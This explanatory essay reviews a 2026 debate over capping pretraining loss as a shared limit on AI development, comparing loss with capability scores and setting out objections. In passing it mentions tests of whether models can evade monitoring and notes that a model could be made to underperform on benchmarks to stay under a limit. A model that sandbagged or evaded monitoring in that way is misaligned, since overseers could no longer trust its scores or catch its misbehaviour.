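Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

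loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means 50%.

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly when models get better at predicting text, and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not exceed a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Developers could use his measure to decide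 when to stop and investigate, but they would need direct tests to identify the capabilities.

The limit might apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and a little over one at the new rate. The estimate is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

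Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures that show how little loss can reveal about a finished model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

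A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This pattern isn't entirely due to Anthropic's private benchmarks, because o3 also scores 18 points above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's public index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

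These figures are a convincing case against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed "other measurements". The figures also describe a period that may be over. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have done little to slow progress then. The loss is now falling quickly again, so the same limit could slow progress considerably.

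Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, but the second divides it into 30% more tokens. If the first model's loss is 0.90, the second's is 0.90 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments would be easy.

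Kaplan's more serious worry is that developers could respond to a limit by pretraining smaller models and pushing reinforcement learning harder, which might make the models less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's related concern that developers could spend the pause finding better training methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss these objections for the AI Futures Project and still support a limit, though they prefer other ways to slow down. They think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect unused discoveries to pile up during a pause, and progress to jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. Developers could also cheat. A model that never predicts the letter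 Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues still think a delay would be worthwhile, and they think developers could improve the standard over time. They would support the standard much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms. They aren't troubled by the difficulty of choosing the right level for a limit, because they think the case for slowing down is already clear. For anyone who agrees, a more accurate forecast of either kind has little value in deciding whether to start, because it wouldn't change the decision.

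Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together. Faisal lists three: a capability score taken after post-training, such as the Epoch index; direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

This combination fits the decision better than any single number. The index would register gains from reinforcement learning, and the monitoring tests would show whether developers could still catch a model that misbehaved. But an index score is available only once a model is largely finished, while developers can measure loss during pretraining and stop partway, so dropping loss altogether would be a mistake. A company could also manipulate the index by making its model underperform on benchmarks to stay under a limit.

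Small slowdowns are hard to verify with any of these measures. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. At 14 points a year on the public index, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. The 90% interval for a leading model's score is often several points wide, so outsiders could not reliably detect the delay from the index and would need the company's training records to confirm it.
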